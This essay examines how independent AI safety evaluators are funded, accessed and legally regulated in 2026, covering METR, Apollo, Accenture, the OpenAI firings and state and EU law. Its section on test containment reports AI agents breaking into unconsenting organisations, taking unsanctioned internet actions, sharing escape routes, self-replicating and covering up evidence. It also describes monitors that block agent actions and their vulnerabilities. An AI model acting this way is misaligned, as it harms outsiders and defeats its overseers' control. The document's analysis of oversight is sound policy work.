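Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the same White House accord. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by commissioning a document review, without giving anyone standing access to its offices or systems. The evaluators' open letter also cites public posts by Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis as examples of calls from AI companies for embedded evaluators.

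Google and Meta both let METR examine their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. Apollo also assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 for sabotage, evaluation awareness and attempts to escape oversight, among other things. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models with automated checks and attacks by specialist teams, and that much safety testing across the industry still takes place inside the companies.

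## Incentives and risks of relying on outside critics

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give METR access to their internal systems. Both companies agreed because they expected to gain from it. Either can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR's staff know this when they decide how harshly to criticize them.

### What each side gains and risks

A company that invites outside scrutiny learns about faults in its systems. It also gains credibility, because customers, investors and lawmakers have good reason to discount its own safety claims. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. The test, published in March 2026, found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI learned of similar vulnerabilities in its own system from the pilot that summer.

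A company that lets in outside evaluators risks its secrets and its reputation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that both matter more to AI developers that hope to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Thieves can also target the evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

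Critics gain influence and records that they could not get any other way. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. If a company shuts out an evaluator, the evaluator loses its best material and part of the reason people listen to it.

### A harsh report as a repeated choice

A simple model shows how strong the pressure on an evaluator can be. Suppose a company invites the evaluator back with probability *p* after a mild report and with a lower probability *q* after a harsh one, and that an evaluator who is not invited back never returns. If it always writes mildly, it can expect *p* / (1 − *p*) further assessments. If it writes one harsh report and mild ones from then on, it can expect *q* / (1 − *p*). The harsh report therefore costs it

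(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

future assessments. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5, the cost is four assessments. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, the drop is just as large but the cost is only 0.8, because the evaluator had little future work to lose. Evaluators with the most secure access are thus under the most pressure to keep it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that standing access will produce blunter reports.

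An evaluator is under less pressure when it assesses several companies. With four such relationships at *p* = 0.9, it expects 36 further assessments, so it loses 11 per cent of its future work if it offends one company, compared with 44 per cent if that company were its only one. Reuters reports that the AI companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator depend on a single company.

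After each harsh report, a company can drop the critic to avoid another, but praise from a friendlier replacement will be less credible. This loss of credibility deters the company only if the public knows it dropped the critic. In the pilot for METR's Frontier Risk Report, companies could withdraw without public notice until late in the process, so a company could have left with little harm to its reputation.

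METR's record is the best evidence against the worry. It published the faults in Anthropic's monitoring in March and criticised the company's staff survey in May, but Anthropic still let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September and gave it employee-like access in October. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the report on the Hugging Face attack. At least for METR, *q* is well above zero.

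METR is an unusual case, however, because it is the best-known evaluator. Dropping it in the autumn of 2026 would have made headlines, while a company could drop a small evaluator without anybody noticing. The record also includes only what METR chose to publish, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected their drafting. METR's continued access may therefore mean that companies tolerate harsh reports, or that METR avoided criticism they would not tolerate.

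Anthropic's access tiers make it explicit that the company will repeatedly decide how much access newer evaluators get. It will consider widening SecureBio's access only after the current review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to soften its criticism.

Governments can also block outside evaluators' access to models. According to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026. The institute is publicly funded and does not need the companies' fees, but this did not protect its access.

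### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It relies on foundations and individual donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable because donors may spread commitments over several years.

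METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in API credits during the Hugging Face investigation. The new funding commitments would cover that sum more than 170 times, so METR could probably afford to pay for such work itself. But it could not buy the transcripts, the unreleased models or the higher rate limits. METR therefore depends on developers mostly for their permission, and more donations cannot change that.

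An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the company. AFP reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's stated rule on donations covers companies and their employees but does not mention investors in those companies. METR says that if it cannot remove a conflict of interest, it discloses the conflict in the relevant report. A company can also influence an unpaid assessment. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide points out.

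Apollo takes the opposite approach to fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and grants or investment from companies it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular conclusion, but the evaluator can still hope for another contract. In the simple model above, that hope has the same effect as a fee that depends on the outcome, though the effect is weaker and comes later.

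Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work, and the partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for business customers, it would damage a product that its parent company helps those customers adopt.

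*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares financial dependence of this kind with that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and did not act on signs of fraud. The paper adds that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management, even without fraud. The comparison suggests that good intentions are a poor safeguard and that readers should give more weight to Faculty's criticism of Claude than to its praise, though it does not show that Faculty will soften its findings.

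Developers also pay for academic work. Google DeepMind co-funds the 2026 call for multi-agent research, and OpenAI has contributed to the Alignment Project. A university researcher who tests public models with such a grant can publish without anyone's approval, and several funders usually share the decision about her next grant. The developers' influence is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. The 2026 call, for example, will fund little research on the kind of agent teams that developers run internally. The funders may consider agents with different owners a more neglected problem, but the call still offers little funding to researchers who want to study a developer's own agents.

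Anthropic accepts that direct payment is a stopgap, and says that governments or a pool should eventually fund evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie cite a German precedent, an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. It was the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection bodies. When many firms pay into one fund, no single firm can cut off an inspector's income, but this helps only if the firms do not also choose their own inspectors.

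### The open letter on commercial ties

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. According to AFP, the signatories want evaluators that meet at least three conditions:

- no leading AI company owns or governs them;
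- they have no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- they accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

METR appears to meet all three conditions. Apollo's published rules satisfy the condition on payment, since the letter allows a developer to pay a fixed fee. Accenture has trouble meeting the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide observes, because of its joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that the group is not significant for a company of Accenture's size. Nobody has set a threshold, but most people would consider a group with tens of thousands of trained staff significant.

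The conditions concern money and ownership, so an evaluator could meet them all and still depend on the developer for access. They also leave out personal ties. Koivula and Tlaie mention evaluators who hold shares from an earlier job at an AI company or later join a company they have assessed. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of these researchers work at organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from a bigger market for evaluations. However, their proposals would make their own work more demanding, which counts in their favour.

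### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as executives. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both connect their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking secrets. He denies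 ever leaking any.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for firing her, that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She too considers the reasons inadequate, and thinks the dismissals warn other staff against raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

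OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also say that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The company told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

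That last statement implies that the work with the evaluation group was part of the case against them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources also said that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The two sides therefore seem to agree that contact with evaluators played a part, but they disagree about whether it broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the firings.

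Outsiders cannot settle this on the published evidence. OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment on the dismissals, possibly out of discretion, a duty of confidentiality or concern for its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI also fired two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. This shows that the company was strict about leaks long before it talked of embedding evaluators, but not that it was fair in dismissing the three.

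The effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether they can tell which conversation with an evaluator crossed the line. If they cannot, their safest course is to say as little as possible. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry about searches of their personal phones. He is not a neutral witness, but the incentive he describes is real. Anyone investigating a multi-agent incident would then lose information that logs rarely contain, such as who decided to ignore a warning or why a team discarded its early runs. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what its staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing anybody's dismissal.

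Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreement suggests that it did not, although the agreements with Apollo and Transluce limit which employees they can talk to.

### When the test does the damage

The people most at risk from an outside test may have no connection to the developer or the evaluator. Anthropic's Claude models broke into organisations that had not agreed to any experiment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the evaluator Irregular had left the test machines online. Such misunderstandings are more likely when one company builds the test and another supplies the model, because each may assume that the other has checked that the machines are offline.

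The UK AI Security Institute's main job is testing AI, yet agents in its July 2026 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Public funding and expertise evidently do not guarantee that a test stays contained.

Following the statistical advice to make many runs increases this danger. Suppose that in a badly isolated test, one run in 1,000 leads to an attack on a real system. A researcher who makes 59 runs, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-20 event, has a 6 per cent chance of causing at least one attack. With 1,000 runs, the chance is 63 per cent. Groups of agents add to the risk, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the others, as happened at OpenAI.

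Switching off the test machine may not end an incident either. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves to another machine and run there. Researchers have to study this ability somewhere, and a leak in such a test would be worse than one in a simulated market.

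MINT Research lists the recommendations that resulted from Anthropic's account of the Claude incidents, which cover internet paths, monitoring, transcript review and vendor assurance. To follow them, a tester would check every route from the test machine to the internet before a run, watch the agents during it and read the transcripts afterwards. A developer would also inspect an outside supplier's set-up instead of relying on the supplier's description.

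In September 2026, METR published the design of a simple monitor that reviews an agent's actions one at a time and can block bad ones before they take effect. METR also described the assumptions that must hold for the monitor to work and the questions that remain open. On 6 October, it added that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system, because agents have started to cover up evidence.

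A week later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for stricter rules, Reuters reports. They want developers and testers of models with strong hacking abilities to adopt high-assurance containment immediately, and to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first. They also want an international body to set the standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign. He sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, the case for containment standards stands, because they are meant to prevent engineering failures.

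Most of these changes are still recommendations and designs, and it is too early to tell whether outside tests have become safer. A small university group may not be able to afford better containment, and an agent in a completely isolated environment may more easily recognise that it is being tested. But a cybersecurity test can harm strangers who never consented to it, so the tester should bear these burdens. A researcher who cannot afford proper isolation can still study price-fixing or neglected teamwork with simulated tools, which have no internet access.

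### What the law changes

The summer's incidents gave lawmakers a reason to act. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on leading AI developers called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The main legal arrangements differ in how much choice they leave to the developer.

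| | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the developer must show | Agent experiments before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | Left open | Only if the developer includes them |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Compliance, with a published summary | Only where the rules under audit cover them |
| California's auditor registry | The developer, if it hires an auditor | A registry does not decide this | A registry does not decide this | A registry does not decide this |
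| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission | The model, through an API or its source code | Mostly exempt |

The one-page White House accord of September 2026 encourages each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The companies signed it voluntarily, and it has no formal means of enforcement. CNBC notes that it doesn't specify how evaluators are funded, what they can see or whom they report to. A company that replaces a harsh critic with a gentler one still complies. In terms of the model, the accord lets each company choose its own *q*.

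From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to respond to a harsh audit by ending audits altogether, but they can still replace the auditor. The summaries will also give the public less information than full reports would. Because a compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its rules, it would cover an experiment with 1,000 internal agents only if those rules deal with internal experiments.

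In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a state registry of AI auditors and the other a framework for what its supporters call independent verification organisations. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that developed the idea, wants governments to license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start approving everything. A registry can help companies find qualified auditors and help readers recognise unqualified ones, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to hire an auditor.

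A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the same kind of organisation into federal law. OpenAI supports that part of the bill, and Fathom helped to draft it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for verification outside the AI companies, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would make each evaluator less dependent on one customer, but it would also let customers choose the most lenient evaluator unless somebody checks the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The same law barred those firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A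 similar rule for AI would probably have forced Accenture to choose between its two roles at Anthropic.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert whom the Commission appoints has no reason to fear losing the developer's goodwill. She may want the Commission to appoint her again, but it has less to lose from a harsh report than the developer does. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice, by contrast, promise qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, but usually pick the evaluators themselves.

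The Act's weakness is that it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have had no power to evaluate the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether a test that escapes onto the internet counts as such testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is more plausible for models on sale in Europe than for experiments on a developer's own servers.
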